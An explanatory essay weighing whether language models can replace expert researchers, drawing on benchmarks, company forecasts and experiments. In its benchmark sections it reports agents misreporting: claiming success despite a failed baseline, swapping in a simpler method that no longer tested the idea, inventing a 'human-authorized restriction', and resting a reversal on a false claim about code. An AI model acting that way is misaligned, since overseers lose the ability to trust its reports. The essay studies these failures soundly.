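# Can language models replace expert researchers? What has been claimed, what has been shown and what it costs

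## What research labour consists of and what replacing it would mean

Research automation is the use of machines to do work that scientists, mathematicians and engineers would otherwise do. In the 1970s and 1980s, programs such as BACON searched measurements for simple numerical laws, following rules that their programmers had written out in full. From the 1990s, researchers began using specialised machine-learning systems for narrow tasks such as classification and prediction. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, a survey of AI in the sciences, dates the present phase from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. That release gave researchers in every field access to a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text how to answer requests in ordinary language and write computer code. Researchers now leave such models to work on a problem for hours or days, and some company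 leaders expect an automated researcher within a few years. How likely that is depends largely on what counts as a researcher's work.

### One project from start to finish

The search for a better solid electrolyte, the material that carries lithium ions between the electrodes of a solid-state battery, involves nearly every kind of research work. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses this search as its running example.

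The project starts with choosing a question. A chemist could try to make the material conduct better, stay more stable where it touches the electrode, or be easier to manufacture. Software that proposes new materials can optimise for any of these, but somebody has to judge which problem is holding the field back and which the laboratory can test. The chemist then reads prior work. A specialist also knows things that were never published, such as which recipes leave impurities that the published protocol does not mention, and which families of candidates several groups tried and dropped without reporting it. Designing the study means deciding what to calculate, what to make, and what result would count against the idea. Building and running the study is slow. A quantum-mechanical calculation on one candidate takes hours and gives only a proxy for stability, and trying to make the material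 can take months.

Interpreting the result takes a different skill. The standard electrical measurement combines the resistance of the crystal, the boundaries between its grains and the electrode contacts, and the chemist has to separate them. If the conductivity comes out far below the calculated value, the sample may be bad, the simulation may rest on a wrong assumption, or the ions may move by a mechanism nobody considered. In any of these cases the chemist has to revise the design, and sometimes the question, though finished papers seldom record this backtracking. Someone must then write up the result and also establish that it is new and true, which means searching for earlier reports, repeating measurements and answering reviewers. Eventually, other groups must be able to replicate it.

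For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers on behalf of the research organisation Epoch AI. They described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, and thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. According to *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Epoch AI's summary of the same interviews, hypotheses came quickly and implementation took most of the time, though both were crucial. A system could therefore do the work that fills most of a project's hours without replacing what might be called research judgement: deciding what to study, what evidence would settle it, when to abandon an approach and when a result is good enough.

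### Agents, scaffolds and verifiers

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. It plans, writes code, runs it, reads the output and continues without a person at each step, whereas a plain chatbot stops after answering.

The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and sometimes helper agents. Bisht and colleagues find that most systems called "AI scientists" share a few components: literature search, code execution, a shared notebook and several agents in different roles, usually including a critic. A minority also control laboratory equipment. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly simple scaffold for mathematics and machine learning. An ordinary coding agent, which can edit files and run commands, works in a sealed-off part of the computer. It is given a file of standing rules (such as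 changing one variable per experiment and running a quick check before a full test), a running report and a to-do list. The agent's longest unattended session lasted over 20 hours.

An agent working alone for that long needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. A verifier is an automatic check of whether, or how well, an attempt succeeded, such as a test score or a proof checker. A proof checker accepts a mathematical argument or returns a detailed error within seconds, so an agent can fail many times and keep trying. The battery chemist has to rely on a calculation that takes hours, followed by a synthesis that takes months. No verifier exists for the question of whether conductivity was the right property to pursue. That question is open-ended, and only people who know the field can judge an answer to it.

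### Three grades of autonomy

The phrase "AI did the research" can describe three different arrangements. In *assisted computation*, an expert sets the question and the method, and the system carries out the steps. For example, a chemist gives the system two hundred compositions and names the calculation to run on each. The system writes the scripts, restarts the jobs that crash and returns a table. In *delegated research*, the expert sets only the question, such as which added element would make an electrolyte conduct better at room temperature without making it unstable. The system chooses how to search and returns a few candidates with its reasons, and the chemist judges them. In *independent discovery*, no expert takes part. The system concludes that the electrolyte's contact with the electrode now limits performance more than its conductivity does, designs a study, has the material made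 and measured, and establishes that the result is new, true and worth having.

Zimmer and colleagues have published a scale of their own, with five levels, which fits over these grades reasonably well.

| Level | What the AI does | What the researcher does | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Classical | Nothing | Everything | None |
| 1, Consultant | Answers questions about concepts and literature | Asks, evaluates | Short of assisted computation |
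| 2, Typist | Writes code and text without running it | Thinks, reviews, decides | Assisted computation |
| 3, Collaborator | Implements, runs and corrects one task at a time | Reviews each output, assigns the next task | Assisted computation |
| 4, Research associate | Runs a loop of experiments from a research plan | Steers, audits | Delegated research |

The fit is only approximate in places. A Level 3 agent already works out how to do each task. A researcher using a Level 4 agent gives it goals, measures of success, constraints, failed approaches and promising directions as well as a question, so the request already contains part of the design. The scale also stops short of independent discovery. At Level 4 the researcher still checks correctness, decides what merits publication and confirms originality, since the agent can search the literature but cannot guarantee that an idea is new.

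Other scales do have a higher level, which they reserve for choosing the problem. The top stage of *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a suite of benchmarks, contains 13% of its tasks and covers work that includes defining problems autonomously. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, distinguishes its level 5 from its level 4 by the ability to form research objectives. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the same progression in an engineer's career, from fixing a broken export button on request, to finding out why a network slows down under load, to deciding what the team should build next quarter. A system that chose excellent problems would still fall short of independent discovery if it needed an expert to tell it which of its answers were right.

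### Tasks and jobs

Economists who study automation usually count tasks instead of occupations. Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation* uses the economist David Autor's definition of a task, "a unit of work activity that produces output", and gives secretaries and software engineers as examples of occupations that still exist although technology has changed their daily work.

The usual list of tasks is O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs. It is too coarse for this purpose. Under its nearest equivalent to an AI researcher, one task is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost anything such a person might do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore breaks AI research and development into more than sixty tasks in six categories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives them short names:

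- Decide: what to work on, what to continue, where to put resources
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users
- Analyze: experiments, models, outside work
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status, decisions

The taxonomy splits a task wherever AI might take over its parts at very different times. "Run", for example, is divided into watching experiments in progress, keeping the computing clusters healthy and keeping the public service stable.

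They then rated each task from 0 to 5. At 0 AI adds nothing, and at 1 it is occasionally useful for looking things up or polishing prose. At 2 it assists while a person leads the work. At 3 it collaborates, doing large parts of the task under close direction. At 4 it leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. At 5 it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective", but the scale has become popular.

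Anthropic has applied this scale to its own work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's model Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and no measured part was at level 5. *ZGCM-1* used a similar five-level scale, on which nine of its builders each rated 11 kinds of task. Only one of the 99 ratings was at the top level. The builders saw much more room for autonomy in operational tasks than in design.

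Decide seems to be at the low end of the scale. Pistillo and colleagues judge decision-making the function that companies have delegated least. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's categories and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. OpenAI's finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because a decision about what to study takes far fewer words than a training program. All of these are also developers' estimates of their own tools.

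Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. Amdahl's law is the simplest version of this arithmetic. If AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*). If agents do 90% of a hundred-day project ten times faster, the project takes 19 days. Even if they were infinitely fast, it would take ten days, because the specialist would still have to do the remaining 10%. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that keeping each remaining step in human hands becomes more expensive, which gives companies a growing incentive to hand it over to AI.

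A job can also remain after many of its tasks have been automated. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher tries agents on parts of their own work, such as moving an article to another website (the agent failed on the footnotes), and estimates when agents will succeed. The researcher does not expect to be out of a job by then. Other tasks may become unnecessary. Epoch AI suggests that AI systems might have no use for the memos in which human researchers summarise their findings. To replace an expert researcher, then, agents would have to do every task on which the result still depends, including those that take an afternoon, to a standard that another expert would accept and at an affordable cost.

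### The strong claim and the strong denial

OpenAI has given the most definite dates. In a livestream in October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, added that the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal, defining an intern as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It kept March 2028 as the date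 for the full researcher.

Others are vaguer about the date. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) records that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away". Jack Clark of Anthropic went further, arguing that in the near future AI systems could become able to "autonomously design, build and train more capable successors", and that each version of Claude might come from the one before it "without human involvement" (Axios, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026).

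These forecasts differ in what they predict. OpenAI wants a researcher that works "under human supervision", and says that people still set its priorities and judge which results to pursue. A system that is very good at delegated research might meet that target. Clark describes something much closer to independent discovery, in one field. Pistillo and colleagues interpret the companies as expecting all human direction and review of AI research to end in 2027 or 2028, which is more than OpenAI promises in its own words.

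Bisht and colleagues argue that today's agents are the wrong kind of system for independent discovery, at least in the natural sciences. They accept agents as "co-scientists", meaning that people still do at least one of four tasks: specifying the problem, operating the instruments, carrying out the physical experiments or interpreting the results. Their argument excludes mathematics, where checking is fast, so proofs found by AI do not count against it. Most of the companies' forecasts concern AI research, where experiments are computer programs, so the two sides disagree less directly than their language suggests.

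One argument is that a person still chooses the research question before the agent starts work, and that AI methods draw researchers towards questions that are easy to quantify because these methods need numbers to optimise. The evidence cited is an analysis of 41.3 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics under study shrank by 4.63%.

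Another difficulty is that the models learn from published papers, which leave out laboratory know-how and failed attempts, though both matter. In a 2016 study, a model trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose better reaction conditions than experienced chemists did. Training on more papers with the same omissions would not supply the missing information.

Bisht and colleagues also think that training models on human preferences pulls their ideas towards consensus. To test this, they asked 12 leading models to propose new hypotheses extending published papers in materials science and biology. On the materials papers, proposals from different companies' models were nearly as alike as repeated proposals from a single model (0.64 against 0.72 on a measure of similarity in meaning). Asking ten models once each, instead of one model ten times, raised the effective number of distinct hypotheses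 only from 2.9 to 3.6. The test didn't include human scientists, so we don't know how varied ten chemists' hypotheses would have been.

Finally, they complain that most scientific benchmarks reward a single correct prediction, whereas researchers have to change course when the evidence changes. They cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%.

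Bisht and colleagues doubt that larger models and better scaffolds will fix these problems. They argue that a scaffold can only choose among ideas the model already produces. In the same evaluation, the underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the scaffold for 1.5%. They do not count AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample, because people had stated the problem and fixed the test of success long before. Human scientists are also biased and often wrong, but Bisht and colleagues say AI should be compared with science as a whole, which has peer review and replication to catch individual errors, while a second AI system tends to repeat the first one's ideas. They do not rule out an autonomous AI scientist, but they think it would need a different design, with simulators as verifiers during training, a lasting record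 of the system's beliefs and its confidence in each, and a public register of AI-generated hypotheses that includes the failures.

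## How results change when expert guidance is withdrawn

When an agent produces good research, a scientist has often told it in detail how to proceed. *ASI-BENCH* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) measured how much such instructions matter by giving agents the same projects several times, with less guidance each time. The benchmark contains 60 projects in 11 fields, from astronomy to robotics, which more than 40 experts spent over 31,000 hours selecting, building and checking. In each project, the agent receives data and a scientific goal, and a program scores its results, such as a prediction or a set of measurements, against a reference solution.

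Each project comes in four versions, which differ only in the instructions:

- B1 gives the whole method, including equations, steps and parameter choices.
- B2 describes the kind of method to use and leaves the details to the agent.
- B3 gives only the goal, the data and a list of required outputs.
- B4 is the same as B3 with true but irrelevant information added.

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 combinations of scaffold and model. They ran each three times, except for Claude Opus 5, which they ran only once. In the table, "xhigh" and "ultra" are settings for how much reasoning a model does.

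| Scaffold | Model | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol (ultra) | 71.8 | 49.6 | 51.6 | 50.4 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol (xhigh) | 62.8 | 43.0 | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 72.3 | 45.8 | 40.7 | 42.4 |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.3 | 63.1 | 35.5 | 33.1 | 35.0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.5 | 36.3 | 31.7 | 29.6 |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.2 | 54.0 | 30.8 | 30.3 | 27.3 |
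| Codex | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57.6 | 35.3 | 29.3 | 30.5 |
| Kimi Code | Kimi K3 | 56.2 | 34.1 | 28.2 | 26.5 |
| Claude Code | Kimi K3 | 55.8 | 35.2 | 27.8 | 29.6 |
| Claude Code | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.9 | 26.5 | 24.8 | 24.4 |
| OpenHands | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50.6 | 24.9 | 21.9 | 25.0 |
| Claude Code | MiniMax M3 | 43.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 |
| Claude Code | Kimi K2.7 | 44.4 | 23.8 | 19.8 | 21.3 |
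| Claude Code | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.0 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Claude Code | MiMo V2.5 Pro | 41.7 | 18.5 | 16.5 | 16.3 |
| OpenHands | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.8 | 16.7 | 15.8 | 16.3 |
| Kimi Code | Kimi K2.7 | 30.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 | 16.2 |
| MiMo Code | MiMo V2.5 Pro | 27.7 | 11.3 | 11.5 | 14.1 |
| | **Mean** | **50.9** | **29.1** | **26.6** | **27.0** |

Agents scored 21.8 points lower on average without the detailed procedure. Removing the description of the method as well lowered their scores by only another 2.5 points, and the distractions made almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents have less trouble choosing a method than turning it into a complete procedure. This fits the agents' use of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), which was 59% higher in B2 than in B1, but only 25% higher in B3. An agent that knows the method but not the steps apparently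 has to reconstruct somebody else's plan, which takes more work than following its own.

### One task at four levels of guidance

In one project, the agent receives snapshots of a pattern changing over time on a flat surface and has to predict what it will look like later. In B1 the prompt states the equation behind the pattern, a variant of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, with the values of its coefficients. It tells the agent to split the pattern into waves. If *kx* and *ky* measure how tightly a wave is packed in each direction, the wave on its own grows or shrinks at the rate

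*L* = −α + *kx*² + μ*ky*² − ν*kx*⁴ − 2γ*kx*²*ky*² − δ*ky*⁴

The squared terms make long waves grow, and the fourth powers make short waves die out. The fourth powers also make the equation hard to simulate. Halving the grid spacing doubles the largest *k*, so the fastest rate rises about sixteenfold, and a simple simulation needs time steps about sixteen times shorter to stay stable. The prompt therefore prescribes the ETDRK4 scheme, which multiplies each wave by its exact growth factor, exp(*L* × time step), and approximates only the way the waves affect each other. The prompt also gives the formula for those effects and the update for every step. The agent mainly has to turn this into working code.

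The B2 prompt no longer gives the equation. It mentions weak damping, growing long waves and fourth-order terms, and recommends a wave-based solver with ETDRK4 or one of two alternatives. The agent has to write down an equation, match the coefficients in the data file to its terms without the help of descriptive names, and build the solver. In B3 it also has to work out the type of equation from the snapshots. B4 adds descriptions of other equations that produce similar patterns, some bad suggestions, and irrelevant text about sport and semiconductor markets.

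This example suggests that the conclusion of Zhou and colleagues is too simple. Between B1 and B2 the agent loses the governing equation as well as the recipe for solving it, so some of the 21.8-point drop may reflect trouble with the physics. The small drop from B2 to B3 doesn't show that agents choose methods well, because an agent that can't carry out a method gains little from being given its name. The top system, GPT-5.6 Sol at the ultra setting, provides better evidence that agents can choose methods well, because it did about as well without the description of the method as with it.

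Better systems also kept more of their score. Between B1 and B3, GPT-5.5 kept 51% of its points, GPT-5.6 Sol kept 65%, and Sol at its highest setting kept 72%. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so dependence on guidance may already be smaller. The scaffold also affected scores, although it made almost no difference in the evaluation that Bisht and colleagues cite. Across the four versions, Kimi K2.7 averaged 27.3 in Claude Code and 19.7 in Kimi Code.

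Zhou and colleagues report no scores for human scientists, who would presumably also do worse without a recipe. Even in B3, people had already chosen the question, collected the data and decided what counted as success.

### Decisions at turning points

*Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from decisions made during research projects about what each result means and what to try next. For about half a year, senior researchers ran agents on 26 computational projects in six fields, including robotics, applied mathematics and biological imaging. The researchers checked on the agents several times a day and often had to overrule them. It was easier for the agents to keep experiments running than to choose ones that advanced the research question.

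The test has 248 cases, each based on one such correction. For each case, a language model, Grok 4.6, went through the history of the finished project and wrote out two plans, the agent's original and a corrected one based on the researcher's intervention and what the project later found. The test-taker sees both plans and the project's files from before the intervention, then picks a plan. The corrected plan counts as the right answer, so guessing would score 50%.

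One of the projects tested whether a small language model improves when its input passes repeatedly through the same layers. The model scored 0 out of 480 on three groups of programming tasks. The agent wrote in its notes that earlier checks had ruled out a scoring fault, and it planned to switch to a larger model. The senior researcher told it to keep the small model and find suitable tasks. A later audit found that the scoring program had graded the model's replies without first extracting the answers, a fault that would also have affected a larger model's scores. Regrading the same replies turned up 70 correct answers.

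In one session of the test, Claude Opus 5 chose the larger model and wrote that "the blocker is not an evaluation bug". It switched to the corrected plan when asked to reconsider, but switched back when asked again, basing the reversal on a false claim about the scoring code.

| Who chose | With project files | Plans only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.5% | 63.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.9% | 58.9% |
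| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.1% | 46.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.1% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.2% | 55.8% |
| Researchers new to the project | 73.4% | not tested |

The model scores are for a medium reasoning setting. With the project files, Astra had the best score at any setting, 63.5%. The human figure comes from 13 doctoral students and postdocs, who could ask an AI assistant about the files but made the final choice themselves.

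Every model did worse when it could read the project's files, probably because the files contain the original agent's explanations as well as its data, and the models treated the explanations as true. In another project, an agent had fixed four of the six parameters of a cloth simulation at zero, then carried that choice forward from run to run until it looked like a rule. Opus defended the choice as a "standing, human-authorized restriction", although no human had authorised it.

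A simple rule such as "start small" wouldn't fix this, because the right change was sometimes to go bigger. In one case the first trial should have been cut from 200 items per condition to 20, but models kept the large trial in seven of ten responses. In another, three training runs were too short to answer the question and should have been replaced with one full-length run, but models kept the short runs in six of ten responses.

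The scores are not error rates for research in general, because Sun and colleagues kept almost only cases on which the models' answers had varied during the test's construction. This removed decisions that the models always got right or always got wrong, and it makes the gap between models and people hard to interpret. The corrected plans also benefit from hindsight. In the programming case, the corrected plan includes repairing the scorer, which the researcher had not asked for at the time, although the fault was already visible in the code. Still, the newcomers had the same files and plans as the models, and they recognised the better decision much more often than four of the five models did.

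### Four attempts at a whole paper

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to hand nearly all of the research over to language models. They built six agents on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one for each stage from having an idea to outlining a paper, and used Claude Code to write the code and the text. They started from more than 135 machine-learning papers, narrowed the agents' ideas down to four, and ran each as a project, but three of the four failed.

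The first failed project was on getting AI agents to cooperate without having trained together, and it failed while the system was still writing and running the code. Two others were about world models, learned simulations that an AI system can use for planning. In one of them, the coding agent hit a time limit with 1% of the training done and replaced the proposed method with a simpler standard one, so the experiment no longer tested the idea. In the other, the plan assumed a fixed dataset, but the system it was supposed to modify has to learn by continual interaction.

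The fourth project was an attempt to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, by measuring how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The method did not work well, and the agents wrote a paper about why. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that required an AI system as first author, accepted the paper. The human reviewer and two of the three AI reviewers gave it 4 out of 6, a borderline accept.

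People stepped in at every stage that required judgment. Trehan and Chopra asked the researchers who wrote the source papers which ideas were good and feasible before choosing the final four. The system had an agent for revising failed projects, but Trehan and Chopra ended most failed experiments themselves. In the successful project, the agents did not detect that some of the output was degenerate until a person pointed it out. The agents also tended to report success. They once went on to test a hypothesis even though the baseline, the existing method used for comparison, performed 95% below its published level.

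Four projects are too few to establish a success rate, and the models used are more than a year old. Researchers have since tested newer models in shadow evaluations, in which agents work on the question of an unpublished paper and its authors grade the result. The problem of describing who did the work is less dated. On the conference's form, Trehan and Chopra reported that AI did at least 95% of the writing and that the human part was a final check with minor copy-editing. Their later account mentions two rounds of editing together with Claude Code, the second to tone down exaggerated claims.

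### Full automation at Agents4Science

To support keeping people involved, Bisht and colleagues cite a "controlled study" in which quality declined under full automation. The study is Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, which *Nature Biotechnology* published in January 2026. Its numbers come from the same form, and the organisers compared what authors had reported there about their own papers. The study was not controlled, because nobody assigned research teams to different amounts of automation.

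Authors rated AI's share of the work at four stages: hypothesis, experimental design, analysis and writing. They reported at least 95% AI at every stage for 23.3% of the 253 complete submissions (about 59 papers) and 14.9% of the 48 accepted papers (about 7). At the conference's overall acceptance rate of 19%, about 11 of the 59 would have been accepted. The shortfall of four papers could easily be due to chance, and people who leave everything to an AI system may also differ from other authors in skill or effort. The difference nearly disappears under a looser definition of automation (at least half AI at every stage), which 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers met.

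Acceptance is also a rough measure of quality here. Three language models screened the papers, and only papers with an average score of at least 4 out of 6 reached a human expert. The models disagreed widely, with GPT-5 giving an average score of 2.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro giving 4.2. An automatic check flagged at least one possibly invented reference in more than half of the submissions. The study does show that authors chose to stay more involved in the hypothesis and the design than in the analysis and the writing.

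### What a small share of the decisions is worth

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* supposes that people do only "the single-digit fraction of work that is direction-setting" and Claude handles the rest. The sentence begins with "if" and is used to argue that each researcher could then steer far more work. It is not a finding that people make fewer than 10% of the decisions. The fraction refers to work, not decisions, and unlike several other figures in the essay, it has no endnote explaining a count.

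Waldvogel (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work of building* that the company's later figure of 26% for the work that Claude leads does come from a count, made in an internal review of research tasks. Neither number measures what share of the decisions people make or how valuable those decisions are.

Suppose a project involves two hundred decisions, and it succeeds only if the ten (5%) that set its direction are all right. An expert who gets each of those ten right 98% of the time will get them all right in 82% of projects (0.98¹⁰). A system that is right 90% of the time will do so in 35%, even if it makes the other 190 decisions perfectly. The numbers are invented, and real researchers can often reverse a wrong turn. But while a coding mistake tends to crash the program, an experiment that answers the wrong question can run for weeks without an error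 message. The broken scorer in the programming case was also the kind of mistake that produces no error message, and every later experiment would have depended on it.

Anthropic answers the objection that choosing problems matters most by arguing that most progress in AI is incremental, in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If attempts cost little and failure is obvious, a system can take many wrong turns and still make progress. The essay's best example is a project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Claude-based agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing, but people had chosen the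 problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so the agents' high score was only a partial guide to what Anthropic wanted to know, and the choice of that measure limited what all their other decisions could achieve.

Anthropic also has evidence that its models are getting better at choosing research directions. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers had taken a detour while working with Claude, and asked various models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Anthropic picked moments when the person had gone wrong, while Sun and colleagues picked moments when the agent had, so neither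 result shows who makes better decisions overall. The improvement between models is probably real, though.

It is also getting harder to tell which decisions are human. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis. On questions with more than one reasonable answer, the experimenters randomly chose which option the agent would favour. The analysts went along with that option 86% of the time.

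## Engineering and optimisation measured by a score

Much engineering work comes with a verifier, which might time a program, run tests on a repair or measure the share of images a trained network classifies correctly. Someone still has to choose the score, as people did in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, but after that an agent can work on its own for days.

### The propose-and-score loop

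The agent starts with a working program and its score. It proposes a change, runs the changed program and reads the new score. If the score is better, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it goes back to the earlier version and tries something else.

In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work this way on nanochat, his program for training a small language model. Over about two days the agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together these cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by about 11%. Karpathy wrote that he had not found these changes himself.

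About 97% of the agent's proposals failed to help, and the rest gained only about half a percent each. This success rate is workable, though it would be poor for an engineer, because the program keeps every improvement and a failed proposal takes only a few minutes of computing. If each attempt has a 3% chance of helping, a hundred attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one improvement (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰).

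This only works if the score is reliable as well as easy to obtain. Training a network involves random numbers, so the same program gets a slightly different score each time, and a useless change can look good by luck. Suppose 20 of 700 changes help, and the test passes all of these but also 5% of the useless ones. The agent will keep 20 useful changes and 34 useless ones. If the test passes only one in a thousand useless changes, the agent will probably keep at most one of them. The stricter test takes more compute because the agent has to repeat each run several times, so it needs some sense of which changes are worth the extra runs.

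AI systems already do very well where scores are reliable and easy to obtain. On SWE-Bench, which uses tests to check a model's repairs to real software, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) regards this as close to the most the benchmark can measure. TTT-Discover, a method that keeps training a model while it works on a problem, improved a piece of GPU code used in AlphaFold by more than 15% over the best human versions.

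### The human record on nanoGPT

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes across 77 records. A newer variant counts training steps instead of minutes, and competitors may change only the optimiser (which decides how to adjust the network after each batch of data) and its settings. Bakouch (2026) explains in *the era of (auto) research* that this makes the contest less about fast code and more about finding the best method.

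Prime Intellect, the AI company where Bakouch works, ran 18 models on the optimiser speedrun, 153 runs in all, and reported the results in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. Each agent had eight H200 graphics processors, no internet access and a tuned training program that needed 3,290 steps. The best human entry needed 2,600. To claim an improvement, an agent had to train the network eight times from fixed random seeds, and the average had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries.

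| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result (steps) | Share of gap to human record closed | Running time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 3,160 | 3,120 | 24.6% | 2.7 |
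| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 3,205 | 12.3% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

These results show each model's best run. Prime Intellect usually started three runs per model, compared them after a day and continued only the most promising one. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, so the first-day difference between Fable 5 and Opus 5 means little. The final difference of 194 steps is much larger, though Fable 5 also ran three times as long. The two Claude models still lead when every model gets the same time, number of experiments or amount of output.

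The human baseline is the work of a community of enthusiasts, not of one specialist working for nine days. Contributors to the speedrun can read and build on each other's entries, and nobody has counted their hours. The agents could not look anything up, although some of them may have seen earlier entries in training. Given these differences, it is impressive that Fable 5 recovered about four fifths of the community's improvement. Agents did much worse on a similar test, NanoGPT-Bench from the company Intology, where they had about 2.7 days and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

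Nearly all the models in Prime Intellect's runs had the same good ideas, but the better models ran better experiments. Weak models gave up on an idea after one bad run, or blamed the idea when their own code had crashed. Grok 4.5 twice discarded row normalisation, a useful technique, because of its own scaling bugs. Strong models repeated borderline experiments and retried failed ideas when the program had changed enough to justify it. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting after the recipe had changed. Kimi K3 removed two mechanisms that had helped until a later change made them useless. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began to test pairs of changes that each made results worse alone but improved them together.

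Prime Intellect gave the agents a slightly large estimate of the noise in the score, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise itself. These runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking. In 42 runs the agent also found that running the same program twice with the same seed gives slightly different results, because graphics processors are not perfectly consistent. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so comparing two programs on the same seed can reveal small differences without extra computation.

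One of Kimi K3's experiments shows why the real score matters. A step in the optimiser is supposed to bring a set of numbers close to 1, and the standard version leaves them between 0.68 and 1.13. Kimi K3 found coefficients that brought them to between 0.9991 and 1.0009. This was much better in theory, but the network trained slightly worse, so Kimi K3 dropped the idea.

Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new methods in the models' work. The winning techniques all resembled ones already in the literature. It isn't clear whether the models can't invent new methods or whether this speedrun rewards careful refinement instead.

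Specialists now use agents too, which makes a contest between agents and unaided people somewhat artificial. In a pilot by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, according to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). The comparison doesn't measure how much the people contributed, because both groups were people working with AI.

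### Training better models

Making a whole model better is harder than making one program faster. PostTrainBench tests agents on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions. Agents get small raw models and ten hours on one graphics processor. In early 2026 the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' official versions of the models. Six months earlier the best agent had scored 9.9%, according to *RSI for ML research itself*, a digest of conference papers.

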